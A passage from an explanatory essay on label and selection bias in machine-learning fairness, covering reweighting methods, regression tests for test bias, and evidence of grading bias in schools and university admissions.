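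Sharma and Deshpande also drop the assumption that people fall into two clearly separated classes, by letting the employer leave borderline applicants undecided, perhaps for a human to review. Under the same conditions on the bias, equal opportunity then recovers the right decisions about everyone else, provided those decisions satisfy equal opportunity. They show that repeated bias, for example at successive stages of data processing, can make the method fail even if it could have corrected a single round.

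These theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues built a simulation tool that adds a chosen bias to synthetic data and compares the trained model with the best rule on unbiased data. They tested the theorem's claim about equalized odds when good performers are missing. In their test, group B made up 20% of the population, the best rule misclassified 40% of people, and the model had only seven parameters.

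| Training records | Average agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 records and 90% of B's good performers missing, the model matched the best rule for only about 64% of people in B. With 3,000 records, ordinary training did better than training under equalized odds when 20% or fewer of B's good performers were missing. The 40% error rate makes this a hard test, and an employer with more predictable outcomes might need fewer records.

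More data did not help when the assumptions were false. With 30,000 training records, agreement in B fell to 42.3% when base rates were 80% in A and 50% in B and 40% of B's good performers were missing. Agreement there also fell as B's label error rate moved away from A's. When one feature was blank for everyone in B, average agreement was 63.5%. These results concern equalized odds, so they do not directly test the broader claims for equal opportunity. But unequal base rates cause the same problem for both criteria, because the best rule then selects different shares of the good performers in A and B.

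### Sample weights under other assumptions

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that raters try to be accurate, so the biased labels are as close to the true ones as a given level of bias allows, rather than changed at random. Under this assumption, if the true labels satisfy demographic parity, the true odds of a good outcome in each group are a fixed multiple of the recorded odds.

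Their method finds the multiple by trial. It trains a model and compares the groups' selection rates. In the group with the lower rate, it raises the weights on good records and lowers those on poor ones, then repeats the process until the rates match. The employer does not have to estimate how many labels are wrong, but it must assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen criterion. If base rates really differ, the method removes a real difference. It also leaves the order within each group unchanged, so it would not help the part-time workers in the opening example.

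*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (Du and Wu, 2021) uses sample weights to account for people missing from the file. Each person's sample weight is the overall chance of being in the file divided by that person's own chance. If the file includes 40% of all applicants but only 20% of those from a certain college, each included applicant from that college gets a sample weight of 2.

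The employer can estimate these chances if it has the features of everyone, including people whose outcomes it never saw. To allow for errors, Du and Wu train the model to do as well as possible in the worst case within a range around the estimates. They assume that, among people with the same features and group, those who would do well are as likely to be in the file as those who would not. The assumption is false if a manager hired people partly on unrecorded impressions.

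### When past discrimination makes the model favour its victims

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) studies this kind of hidden selection. In the hiring version of its model, a manager correctly predicts each applicant's performance from the file and from unrecorded impressions, but requires a higher predicted performance to hire someone from group B. The employer then trains an algorithm on the performance of the people the manager hired.

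Suppose that in both groups, half of the applicants with an ordinary file interview well and have an 80% chance of doing well in the job. The other half interview badly and have a 40% chance. The manager hires anyone from A with a chance above 35%, but requires a chance above 55% from B. The manager therefore hires everyone from A with an ordinary file, and 60% of them do well. Among applicants from B with an ordinary file, the manager hires only those who interviewed well, and 80% of them do well. A model trained on these hires that uses only the file and the group will predict 60% for A and 80% for B.

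Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They proved that, for any given file, raising the manager's bar for B either raises the model's prediction for B or leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the manager's predictions contain random errors, provided those errors meet a mild condition. It also implies that a model trained on the hires of managers who favoured a group may underrate that group.

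The result depends on what the employer asks the model to predict:

| Label | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, among people hired | 60% | 80% |
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | 100% | 50% |
| Hired and did well, with rejected applicants counted as failures | 60% | 40% |

With the second and third labels, the model inherits the manager's bias. The second is common in software that automates hiring, according to research that Rambachan and Roth cite. The bias is also not guaranteed to reverse if managers rate B's performance unfairly after hiring, because the proof assumes an unbiased label. If the model cannot use group membership and the file does not reveal it, the effect can be in either direction, since B's unusually good records also raise predictions for people in A with similar files. The proof does not cover managers who rely on stereotypes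 or judge one group less accurately.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with police records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some searches to create datasets with different degrees of bias against African Americans, and withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the bias grew, a model trained to predict whether a search found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, but models trained to predict whether officers searched someone, or whether they both searched and found contraband, placed more there.

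Bias reversal does not make the predictions correct. In the hiring example, lowering B's cut-off would add to B's existing advantage. The order within B can also be wrong. Suppose applicants with a strong file have a 90% chance of doing well if they interview well and a 60% chance if they don't. The manager hires every B applicant with a strong file, and 75% do well. The model then predicts 80% for B's ordinary files and 75% for B's strong files, although the true figures are 60% and 75%. Changing B's cut-off cannot correct this ranking. If the employer had recorded the interview results, the model could have used them and avoided this error.

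### When sample weights do harm

The most common sample weights make group and outcome statistically independent in the training data, as Z does in Blum and Stangl's model. Each person's weight is the share of people in their group times the share with their outcome, divided by the share with both. These weights help if the recorded difference in outcomes between the groups is false. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the difference is real and every label is correct.

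They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group size and base rate, training on 7,000 people and testing on the other 3,000. The outcome was an event such as an illness. It occurred in 10% of one group and in about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of the other, which made up either a fifth or half of the population.

With logistic regression, the sample weights made the groups' rates of missed cases more similar, but partly because the model missed more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was the minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from this increase. When that group was the majority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by only 2.0 percentage points.

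The sample weights pull each group's predictions towards the overall base rate. Small groups lose more because that rate is closer to the larger group's rate. The same pull can help a small group with a lower base rate, and in one such group the share of missed cases fell by 11.2 points.

Ionescu and colleagues found the same harm to the higher-rate minority with all six learning algorithms they tried, with increases of 3.9 to 6.2 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points each time, so an institution that checked only accuracy would not notice the harm. With a decision tree, the groups' shares of missed cases differed by 0.3 points without the sample weights and by 4.3 points in the opposite direction with them.

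The researchers used no real data and did not compare sample weights with other remedies. They point out that the harm can become a benefit if the records are biased. If doctors screen a minority less often for postpartum depression, the group's recorded rate may be too low, and sample weights that raise the predictions for the group may correct the error. When fewer people in B than in A have good records, an employer faces the same uncertainty about whether those records are biased.

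A dataset with both biased and more accurate labels can show whether a remedy improves predictions of the real outcome. Defrance and colleagues used a school dataset that is one of the few real examples, and they call for more.

A benchmark with a single set of labels can still show how much control a method gives over the fairness criterion. Defrance and colleagues used census data about public health insurance to test four methods that alter the training data, including one that changes labels and one that resamples groups. The four methods struggled to reach the strictest levels of fairness. One reached those levels for some definitions of the groups, but its chance of ranking a random insured person above a random uninsured one was 63%, compared with 81% for an ordinary model.

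## How can one tell which kind of bias is present?

Most of the examples so far specified who lost points and how many. A real employer has only its files, and if these show lower grades for B than for A, the difference could have several causes. The usual first check is a regression test that psychologists developed for entrance exams.

### Comparing the two groups' prediction lines

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, studied the SAT at three American colleges. She called a test biased for a group if its predictions for that group are consistently too high or too low. Personnel psychologists usually look for such errors with the regression model of Cleary (1968), an article also titled *Test Bias*:

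outcome = b₀ + b₁ × measure + b₂ × group + b₃ × (measure × group)

The measure can be a model's score or a single feature such as grades. Group is 0 for A and 1 for B, so each group has its own prediction line. The coefficient b₂ is the difference between the lines' intercepts (their heights where the measure is zero), and b₃ is the difference between their slopes.

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, describe the usual steps. The researcher first checks whether the full model predicts the outcome significantly better than the measure alone. If it does, the groups' regression lines differ in slope, intercept or both. The researcher then drops the product term to test for a slope difference, and next drops group as well to test for an intercept difference.

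In the running example, suppose the employer has performance ratings that equal true skill plus random noise. In A, the best prediction of the rating from grades is 0.8g. B's line depends on what the instructors did:

- If they took 0.5 off everyone's grades, B's line is 0.4 + 0.8g.
- If they took 2 points off a quarter of the students, B's line is 0.25 + 0.5g.

When everyone in B is marked down equally, the two groups' lines of performance against grades are parallel. At every recorded grade, people from B perform 0.4 better than people from A, so lowering B's grade cut-off by 0.5 treats the groups alike. When only some students in B lost points, B's line is flatter. People from B then perform better than people from A with the same grade if that grade is below 0.83 and worse if it is above. This pattern calls for a smaller feature weight on grades in B.

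The employer should run the test on each feature as well as on the combined score. When the combined score uses A's feature weights, the slope of performance on that score is 1 in A and 0.78 in B. Multiplying B's scores by 0.78 would make the slopes match but leave the ranking within B unchanged. Only a regression that includes both grades and the work-sample test would show that grades should get less weight in B and the work-sample test more.

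### Why the test misleads

Bias in the outcome can hide bias in the measure. Suppose instructors took 0.5 off everyone's grades in B, and managers also rate everyone in B 0.4 too low. B's line falls from 0.4 + 0.8g to 0.8g, the same as A's, and the test detects no bias. If the grades are fair and only the managers are harsh, B's line lies 0.4 below A's and the grades seem to favour B. Researchers who study job tests often report this pattern, in which the tests overpredict minority workers' performance. Harsh ratings are one possible explanation.

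An unreliable measure alone can create an intercept difference. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise, which for grades in A is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Suppose nobody marked B down, but B's schools taught less and its average skill is 1 point lower. The best prediction of a person's skill lies between their grade and their group's average, so B's line is −0.2 + 0.8g. An employer interested only in accuracy would want a higher cut-off for B, even though the grades do not systematically misstate B's skill. If instructors had also taken 0.25 off everyone in B, B's line would be 0.8g, the same as A's, and the test would miss the markdown.

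Aguinis and colleagues calculated how often a statistical test finds an intercept difference that isn't there, assuming a reliability of 0.8, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' average test scores, and a minority that makes up a fifth of the sample. The false alarm rate should be 5%, but it rises with sample size, from 11.7% with 250 people to about 46% with 1,500.

Employers also see performance only for the people they hired. If an employer hires everyone with grades above 1.25, the variance of grades among its employees from A is less than a fifth of the variance among applicants, so it needs more than five times as many records to estimate the slope equally well. If managers also relied on unrecorded impressions, the lines themselves can change. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis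 only in patients they decided to test, partly because of information the model does not receive.

Small groups make slope differences hard to detect. Suppose the slopes are 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, each rating contains noise with a variance of 1, and a fifth of the records come from B. With a random sample of applicants, the employer needs about 430 records for an 80% chance of finding the difference. If it has records only for people with grades above 1.25, it needs about 2,400. In one review cited by Aguinis and colleagues, the median sample across 86 studies of hiring tests published between 1983 and 1994 was 113 people.

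### Simulating the test

Aguinis and colleagues simulated these statistical problems together, drawing 5,000 samples under each of 3,185,000 combinations of conditions. The conditions included the true differences between the lines, the sample size (from 100 to 1,000), the minority's share, the reliability of the test and the ratings, and the share of low scorers missing from the data.

When the slopes really differed, the regression test detected it 56% of the time on average. The true slope differences explained 6.8% of the variation in performance on average, but the estimates put the figure at only 1.1%. Detection was worse under conditions typical of mental ability tests, with an average of 533 people per sample:

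| Variation in performance explained by the slope difference | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 2% | 23% |
| 3% | 31% |
| 4% | 39% |

By contrast, the test found intercept differences too often. When neither the slopes nor the intercepts differed, it still found an intercept difference 9% of the time on average. When the slopes differed and low scorers were missing, the rate reached 82%. In those cases the regression lines really are apart over the remaining range of scores, but it is a mistake to read this as a constant gap that a different cut-off would correct.

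Even very large samples may not be enough to detect a difference in slopes. Rotundo and Sackett found no slope difference in a 1999 study that compared 17,020 white workers with 1,212 Black workers. The correlation between test scores and ratings was 0.15 for the white workers and 0.10 for the Black workers. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 10% chance of detecting a difference of that size. An 80% chance would have required about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, as well as much more reliable ratings. They put the chance at 5% for a second comparison, with 6,296 Black workers, but the correlations there were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.14.

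These results weaken the evidence that slopes are equal, but they do not show that real job tests have unequal slopes. Aguinis and colleagues expect unequal slopes for theoretical reasons, such as that anxiety about confirming a stereotype may affect test results and job performance differently.

### Different histories, the same records

Suppose B's average grade is 0.5 below A's. The next table gives five possible explanations and, for each, what the employer would find if it also had work-sample test results and managers' ratings. In A, the average difference between grade and test result is 0, the variance of that difference is 0.75 and the prediction line is 0.8g.

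| What happened to B | Grade minus test result: average | Grade minus test result: variance | Line predicting ratings from grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lost 0.5 in grades | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 + 0.8g |
| A quarter lost 2 in grades | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 + 0.5g |
| Everyone lost 0.5 in grades and 0.4 in ratings | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8g |
| Everyone lost 0.5 in grades, test and ratings | 0 | 0.75 | −0.1 + 0.8g |
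| Schools taught less, so skill is 0.5 lower | 0 | 0.75 | −0.1 + 0.8g |

If the test is fair, the employer can find the average markdown by comparing test scores with grades, even before it has any performance ratings. A larger variance suggests that some students lost more than others. But if instructors, test assessors and managers all took 0.5 off, the records look exactly like those of a group with less skill, so no analysis of these three measures can tell which happened.

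The same difficulty arises in admissions. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that gender might influence a college's decisions directly, or only influence which department people apply to. Both can produce the same statistics. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, even without hidden common causes, failing to find a statistical link does not establish that decisions were fair. The paper calls fairness "undecidable" in that case.

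The records can sometimes narrow the possibilities. Favier and colleagues proved that if men and women with the same degree are equally likely to do well, plotting the women's recorded success rates against the men's gives a straight line under label bias, whereas under selection bias the women's recorded odds are a constant multiple of the men's. In one of their invented datasets, the success rates for people with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees are 0%, 43% and 50% for men and 0%, 33% and 40% for women. The women's odds are two-thirds of the men's at both the master's and doctoral levels, which fits selection bias. But under label bias, a straight line through the bachelor's and master's rates would put women with doctorates at 39% instead of 40%, and an employer would need well over 10,000 such women to detect that difference. The employer also could not check the assumption that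 men and women with the same degree are equally likely to do well, and without it the records might be accurate.

Missing features can look like biased labels. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) trained a model to predict the scores that admissions officers had given 1,112 applications to a master's programme, on a scale from 4 to 20. The model used the text of the applications and some structured data, such as test scores. The researchers then made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. On average, the model scored the female version 0.67 points higher.

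Models with more information, including past student performance, showed almost no difference, so the first model had probably used gender as a substitute for facts it lacked rather than picking up a preference for women from the officers. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing features could also explain why Amazon's hiring tool penalized résumés containing words such as "women's". People usually blame that penalty on biased hiring records. Adding features is a useful check, but the gap could also disappear because the new features contain the same bias as the labels.

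In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) try to detect label bias without outside information. They measure how well a model separates recorded successes from recorded failures in each group, and expect worse separation where the labels are biased. They tested the measure by relabelling successes as failures in public datasets, and report that it detected the added bias. However, an employer has no unbiased copy of its data for comparison, and uninformative grades would also make successes in group B harder to separate from failures. Consistent prejudice can even make successes easier to separate from failures, as in the earlier example of managers who underrated part-time workers, where the unfair deduction made ratings easier to predict.

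Their experiments also suggest checking labels before collecting more data. When they relabelled a fifth of the disadvantaged group's successes as failures, leaving that group out of the training data reduced the gap in equal opportunity in six of eight comparisons, though most of the changes were within the margin of error.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) searches for individual mislabelled cases by finding the training records that contributed most to a model's errors on test cases. This method could expose unfair ratings only if the ratings in the test cases were sound.

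### Evidence from outside the file

Blind regrading tests the instructors' grading directly. The employer, or more realistically the college, removes the names from coursework by both groups and gives it to new graders. It includes work from A because the new graders may be stricter or more lenient with everyone. Suppose the difference between two fair grades for the same coursework has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 50 pieces from each group, the college can estimate a uniform markdown to within about 0.2 points. The differences between the old and new grades also show whether the markdown was uniform. If everyone in B lost 0.5 points, the differences cluster around that value, but if a quarter lost 2 points, about 12 of the 50 pieces stand out. Regrading cannot reveal discrimination that made the work itself worse, for example because instructors gave students in B less help.

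Comparing instructors takes fewer resources. If students are assigned to instructors roughly by chance, and the gap between A and B is close to zero with some instructors but a full point with others, the likely cause is selective marking. If every instructor takes off the same amount, the gap is the same everywhere, and the college cannot distinguish it from a real difference in skill. Comparing schools has the further weakness that schools also differ in how well they teach.

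Old hiring criteria, committee minutes and the files of rejected applicants can help identify selection bias, since they may show whether managers demanded more from B than from A. The written criteria are not enough on their own, because managers may not have followed them.

### Software that guesses who is disadvantaged

A fairness tool can change decisions without anyone investigating which kind of bias is present. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied early-warning systems that predict which students may not finish their programmes, so that advisors can offer help. Colleges usually buy these systems from vendors and can adjust little except the predictions.

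To imitate that situation, the researchers built their own model from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario and treated it as if they could not change it. They used half of the records for training and a quarter for calibrating the predictions and configuring the tools. They tested six published correction methods on the remaining 42,138.

Before any correction, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. Two of the tools assumed that the smaller group, international students, was disadvantaged:

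- Reject Option changed predictions for students whose estimated chance of success was between 40% and 60%. It labelled the international students among them as likely to succeed and the domestic students as at risk. The gap grew from 16 to about 21 points.
- Bias Mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the gap grew to 20 points. Among international students who did not succeed, the share whom the model wrongly expected to succeed rose from 56% to 77%.

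Advisors contact only the students the system labels as at risk, so a supposedly favourable correction could mean that a struggling student is not offered help.

McConvey and colleagues then ran both tools again, this time treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Reject Option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points but missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%. Bias Mitigation changed nothing. The researchers had chosen the group-size rule themselves when they implemented the tools, so the result does not show that every version of these methods is flawed. They also could not tell whether the higher predictions for international students came from algorithmic bias, selective admissions or better support, so neither rule identifies which group needs a correction.

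The paper's title refers to corrections that improve the reported fairness figures while students still face the same errors or worse ones. A third tool nearly equalized the shares of successful men and women whom the model correctly identified. It did so by predicting success for many more people, including 84% of the women who did not succeed, up from 56%, and 73% of the men who did not, up from 41%.

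### A diagnostic sequence

An employer or college could investigate in this order:

1. Check the outcome. Find out who recorded it and whether they knew the person's group. Have someone rate a sample of the work again without that knowledge, or compare the ratings with a more objective result.
2. Find out who is missing. Compare the people who have recorded outcomes with all applicants, and look up the rules that past managers used.
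3. Compare two measures of the same quality, such as grades and a work-sample test. Check whether the average difference between them, or its spread, varies by group.
4. Run the regression test on each feature. Calculate beforehand how small a slope difference the data could reveal, and report the range of plausible differences instead of only whether the result is significant.
5. Trace any gap to particular instructors, schools or managers, and regrade a blind sample.
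6. List the histories that still fit, and count how many decisions would change from one to another.

The outcome check is the step most likely to fail without anyone noticing. If the regression has too few records, the range of plausible slopes will be visibly wide. But if the ratings are biased, the regression may show two identical lines even though both the grades and the ratings are unfair to B.

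## What does the evidence from admissions show?

In the running example, instructors took half a point, or 0.45 standard deviations, off B's grade averages. Researchers looking for such penalties in real marking have mostly found much smaller ones, and not always against the expected group.

### Do teachers mark some groups down?

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that attach different identities to the same piece of work. Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, ran an exam competition in India for 69 children, with a prize worth more than half of their parents' average monthly income. They replaced the children's details with a randomly chosen caste, sex and age on each new cover sheet. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Grading in India*, an average of 43 local teachers graded each exam.

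When an exam was labelled as a lower-caste student's, teachers scored it 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, or at most 1.5 percentage points. The sex and age on the cover made no difference on average. A similar Indian experiment by Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani found a far larger penalty of 0.29 standard deviations for a lower-caste surname. That penalty disappeared among teachers who had done an exercise meant to evoke empathy.

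In the running example, if B's grade averages carried a penalty of 0.08 standard deviations, a common cut-off of 1.0 would select 12.8% of B instead of 14.0%. With a penalty of 0.29, it would select 10.0%.

In the United States, David Quinn asked teachers to judge a piece of writing presented as the work of either a Black or a white child. His Education Next article, *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, reports that teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to place the white child's writing at or above grade level. When they used a rubric with specific criteria, the grades were essentially the same. ASCD's *Can Rubrics Reduce Grading Bias?* puts his sample at 1,549 teachers. Hanna and Linden found no sign that subjectivity mattered, partly because their graders gave partial credit generously, which made even mathematics subjective.

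Experiments show how graders treat strangers' work. To study teachers who know their students, researchers compare the teachers' grades with the results of anonymous exams. *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?* (Lavy, 2008) uses the Israeli school-leaving exams, which students take twice in each subject. Their own teacher grades the first exam. One to three weeks later, they take a state exam with the same format and question bank, and two outside examiners grade it without knowing the student's name or sex.

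Boys scored lower relative to girls when the teacher knew who the students were. This happened in all nine subjects, including mathematics and physics, and the difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. Lavy attributes the difference to the teachers because its size varied with the teachers' sex, age and experience.

Sex bias can also favour boys. Lavy and Sand (2014), in *On The Origins of the Gender Human Capital Gap*, found that primary school teachers whose stereotypes favoured boys raised boys' later achievement and lowered girls'. By the time these girls apply to college, some of the bias may have become a real difference in preparation, and correcting their old grades would not teach them what they missed.

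*Discrimination Goes to School* (Botelho, Madeira and Rangel, 2014), the largest comparison for race, compared teachers' grades with anonymously marked state tests for about 350,000 eighth-graders in São Paulo, Brazil. Black students received lower mathematics grades than white classmates with the same test results, as if they had scored 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations lower on the test. A gap remains in the published version, *Racial Discrimination in Grading* (2015), which also accounts for students' behaviour.

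### Noise that looks like prejudice

Comparing the grades of people with equal test results can suggest bias where there is none. Suppose the instructors in the running example are fair, but B's average skill is 0.5 lower than A's. The work-sample test is noisy, so an applicant from B who matches an applicant from A on the test has probably had slightly better luck. Two-thirds of the variation in test results reflects skill, and the other third is noise. At the same test result, B's expected skill is lower by a third of 0.5, or 0.17. Fair instructors would give B grades that are 0.17 lower on average, and a researcher could mistake this gap for bias.

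*Teacher bias or measurement error?* (Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) measured this effect in the Netherlands, where a primary school teacher's recommendation largely decides which type of secondary school a child enters at about age twelve. Children from poorer or less educated families receive lower recommendations than other children with the same test scores. The researchers used 148,019 students' records, including their other test results, to estimate how noisy each test is, and found that this noise explains 35% to 43% of the gap.

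The rest could be bias, but teachers are also supposed to consider motivation and behaviour, which the tests do not measure. Van Huizen and colleagues also report that the gaps in three earlier studies of grading, including the one from São Paulo, shrank substantially or reversed after a correction for noise. Botelho and his co-authors had described their São Paulo result as robust to such noise. The Brazilian penalty therefore seems small, and may be smaller than the study estimated.

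In 2020, the pandemic closed schools in England, and teachers' grades replaced A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers graded each student and ranked the students within each grade. *Systematic gaps in teacher judgement* (Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, 2025) compared the lowest-ranked student in each grade with the highest-ranked student in the grade below. These students should be nearly equal in ability, so without bias the share of girls should be about the same on both sides of the grade boundary.

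It was 2.3 percentage points higher on the upper side, after adjustment for earlier exam results. The share of white students was 1.2 points higher, and the share of students poor enough for free school meals was 0.9 points lower. The method needs no anonymous exam, so it need not assume that both kinds of assessment measure the same thing. But teachers may draw a boundary where they see a real gap in achievement. Without the adjustment, the differences were 3.2, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so part of each reflected earlier achievement, and some of what remains might too.

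*Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement* (2026), by the same researchers, again reports bias in favour of girls and white students, and finds that students just above a boundary were significantly more likely to go to university.

The English exam regulator, Ofqual, reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same grades. According to *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment* (Lee and Newton, 2021), Ofqual found that the 2020 grades did not systematically disadvantage students by protected characteristics, such as race and sex, or by social background. But Ofqual compared these grades with the mainly exam-based results of 2018 and 2019. A small bias among students at the boundaries could be hard to see in that comparison, which would also miss any unfairness common to exams and teachers' assessments.

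How much the penalty varies within the group matters more for the choice of remedy than its average, and the studies agree more on this variation than on the penalty's size. In São Paulo, Botelho and colleagues found a clear racial gap among students new to a teacher but no significant gap among those the teacher had taught before. In India, Hanna and Linden found more discrimination in the exams a teacher graded early, when the teacher was still unsure what a normal score looked like. They found a penalty only among lower-caste graders. In Israel, the gap varied by teacher.

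If these patterns carry over to grade averages, some members of a group lose more than others, and a lower cut-off for the whole group cannot fully correct for this. Averaging grades from many teachers evens out some of the differences between students, but less so if harsh teachers repeatedly grade the same students.

### Whose results do grades and tests overpredict?

Even fair grades may predict college results poorly for some groups. They may correlate less closely with those results, or they may consistently overpredict or underpredict them.

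Several groups usually regarded as disadvantaged earn lower college grades than their high school grades and test scores predict. In her 1966 study of the SAT, Cleary found no significant racial difference in the prediction lines at two of the three colleges. At the third, the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades, and adding their high school record made the overprediction larger. Mattern and colleagues (2008), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, reported overprediction for Black and Hispanic students across 110 colleges, but women earned better grades than the single prediction line for all students predicted.

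The pattern is similar in England. *Differences in degree outcomes* (Higher Education Funding Council for England, 2014) compared students who entered university with the same A-level grades. Among those with three Bs, 72% of white students earned one of the top two degree classes, compared with 56% of Asian students and 53% of Black students. Women did better than men with the same grades, and students from state schools tended to do better than those from private schools. So A-level grades underpredict the degree results of women and state-school students, and overpredict those of Black and Asian students.

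An overprediction has at least three possible explanations. The first is the noise discussed above, which makes even a fair measure overpredict the results of a less prepared group. The second is that the group is less prepared in ways that neither grades nor tests record. The third is that college treats the group worse. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, list unequal access to learning resources, anxiety about confirming a stereotype and biased graders among the things that can lower a disadvantaged group's college grades.

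The explanations point to opposite remedies. Under the first two, a college interested only in accuracy would ask for higher grades from the overpredicted group, but under the third, doing so would punish applicants for how the college would later treat them. The English figures cover only the degree results that universities awarded, so they cannot show which remedy is right.

Underprediction is open to similar doubts. Garg and colleagues note that college grades vary by subject, so women may earn higher grades than predicted partly because they choose courses with more generous marking.

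Studies disagree about which groups show the stronger correlation between test scores and college performance. Mattern and colleagues found that the SAT predicted first-year grades better for women than for men, and better for white students than for Black and Hispanic students. But a 2020 University of California task force report, quoted by Garg and colleagues, found that test scores had more predictive power for underrepresented groups. Both findings come from students whom colleges had already selected, partly on those scores, and this selection can weaken a correlation by different amounts in different groups.

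Garg and colleagues made their own estimates from the records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They grouped the students by how well-off the student body at their high school was, and treated college grades after the first year as true skill. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, in grade points.

| Feature | Better-off schools | Poorer schools |
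|---|---|---|
| Class rank in high school | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| Admissions test | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| First-year college grades | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Class rank is less informative for students from poorer schools, while the test is slightly more informative. Under the precision rule from the running example, a college should give class rank 2.7 times the weight of the test for applicants from better-off schools, but only 1.4 times for those from poorer ones. Neither feature reveals much, since the estimated noise is two or three points on a scale that ends at 4.0.

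High school grades may predict college performance even less well at the most selective colleges. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, compared first-year grades at several of them. Students with a perfect SAT score of 1600 averaged 0.43 grade points more than those with 1200, while students with a high school average of 4.0 averaged less than 0.1 points more than those with 3.2. Students from richer and poorer backgrounds with the same test score earned similar grades, so accuracy alone gives these colleges no reason to set different test cut-offs by social background.

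### Lower offers in Britain

British universities usually offer applicants a place on condition that they get certain A-level grades. Many now use a group-specific threshold called a contextual offer, which lowers that condition for applicants from, for example, poor neighbourhoods or schools with weak results. If a course normally requires three As, such an applicant might need an A and two Bs.

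The better degree results of state-school students support a lower threshold for them, at least where the group is defined by school. The same reasoning would not support a lower offer for Black applicants as a group, because they get lower degree results than their A-levels predict. A university could still make them a lower offer for reasons other than accuracy, or because it thinks its own teaching or marking causes the gap.

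Boliver, Crawford and colleagues wrote *Admissions in Context* (2017) for the Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity. The report found little evidence that leading universities that took more account of applicants' backgrounds had higher drop-out rates or worse degree results than other selective universities. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the report compared whole universities. Students with lower offers may be too few to change a university's average, even if many of them struggle.

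Comparing all students who had contextual offers with all their classmates would mislead in the other direction. The classmates had to meet higher entry requirements, so we would expect them to do better on average even if the lower offer exactly offset a disadvantage. It is more informative to compare students who only just met the lower offer with students who only just met the standard one. If the two groups earn similar degrees, the reduction is about right for a university that cares only about degree results. If the students who just met the lower offer do better, the university could lower the offer further.

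### Reading grades in the context of the school

American colleges adjust how they read applications more often than they adjust the cut-off. An admissions officer may ask how many advanced courses the applicant's school offered before judging how many the applicant took. The reason, according to Kizilcec and Lee, is that a model that counts grades in advanced courses can penalise students whose schools offer none, and those schools are disproportionately in poor districts.

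"Context" can mean two adjustments, which may have opposite effects. One adds points to every grade from a school whose grades understate its students' ability. The other changes how much grades from that school count. At the first of the two schools in the earlier discussion of repair, half the students in B lost 2 points and the rest lost none. At the second, nobody lost any. An applicant from the first school has recorded grades of 0.8, one from the second has 1.5, and both scored 1.0 on the test.

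| How the college reads the grades | Score, first school | Score, second school |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| With the school's average loss added back | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| With the loss added back and a separate feature weight for each school | 0.91 | 1.14 |

Adding back the average loss puts the applicant from the first school ahead. But grades from that school now predict individual skill poorly, and when the college gives them less weight, the applicant from the second school leads again.

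Texas later made students' rank within their own school decisive with its Top Ten Percent rule, which admitted students at the top of their public high school class regardless of the rest of their application. Such a rule ignores all differences between schools. This is appropriate if schools differ only in how strictly they grade, but if they differ in how much they teach, a college that wants to predict students' results should take that into account.

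### Dropping the test: information against access

Some colleges have gone further and removed a feature, the admissions test. Critics of the tests say that they cost money and favor applicants who can pay for preparation. Defenders reply that without a test, colleges rely on transcripts and letters from schools they already know. Garg and colleagues built their model to weigh these two arguments.

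The college scores applicants as in the running example, but if it requires the test, only a certain share of each group can apply. In the basic model, that share doesn't depend on skill. The college fills its places with the applicants who have the highest estimated skill.

Suppose first that everyone can take the test. Dropping it then always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from each group. What happens to B's share of the places depends on how informative the features are. Write P for the total precision of a group's other features and T for the precision of its test, and let the college's prior knowledge have a precision of 1, as in the running example. At a college that admits fewer than half of its applicants, B's share rises if and only if

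P(A) × (1 + P(A) + T(A)) / [P(B) × (1 + P(B) + T(B))] < T(A) / T(B)

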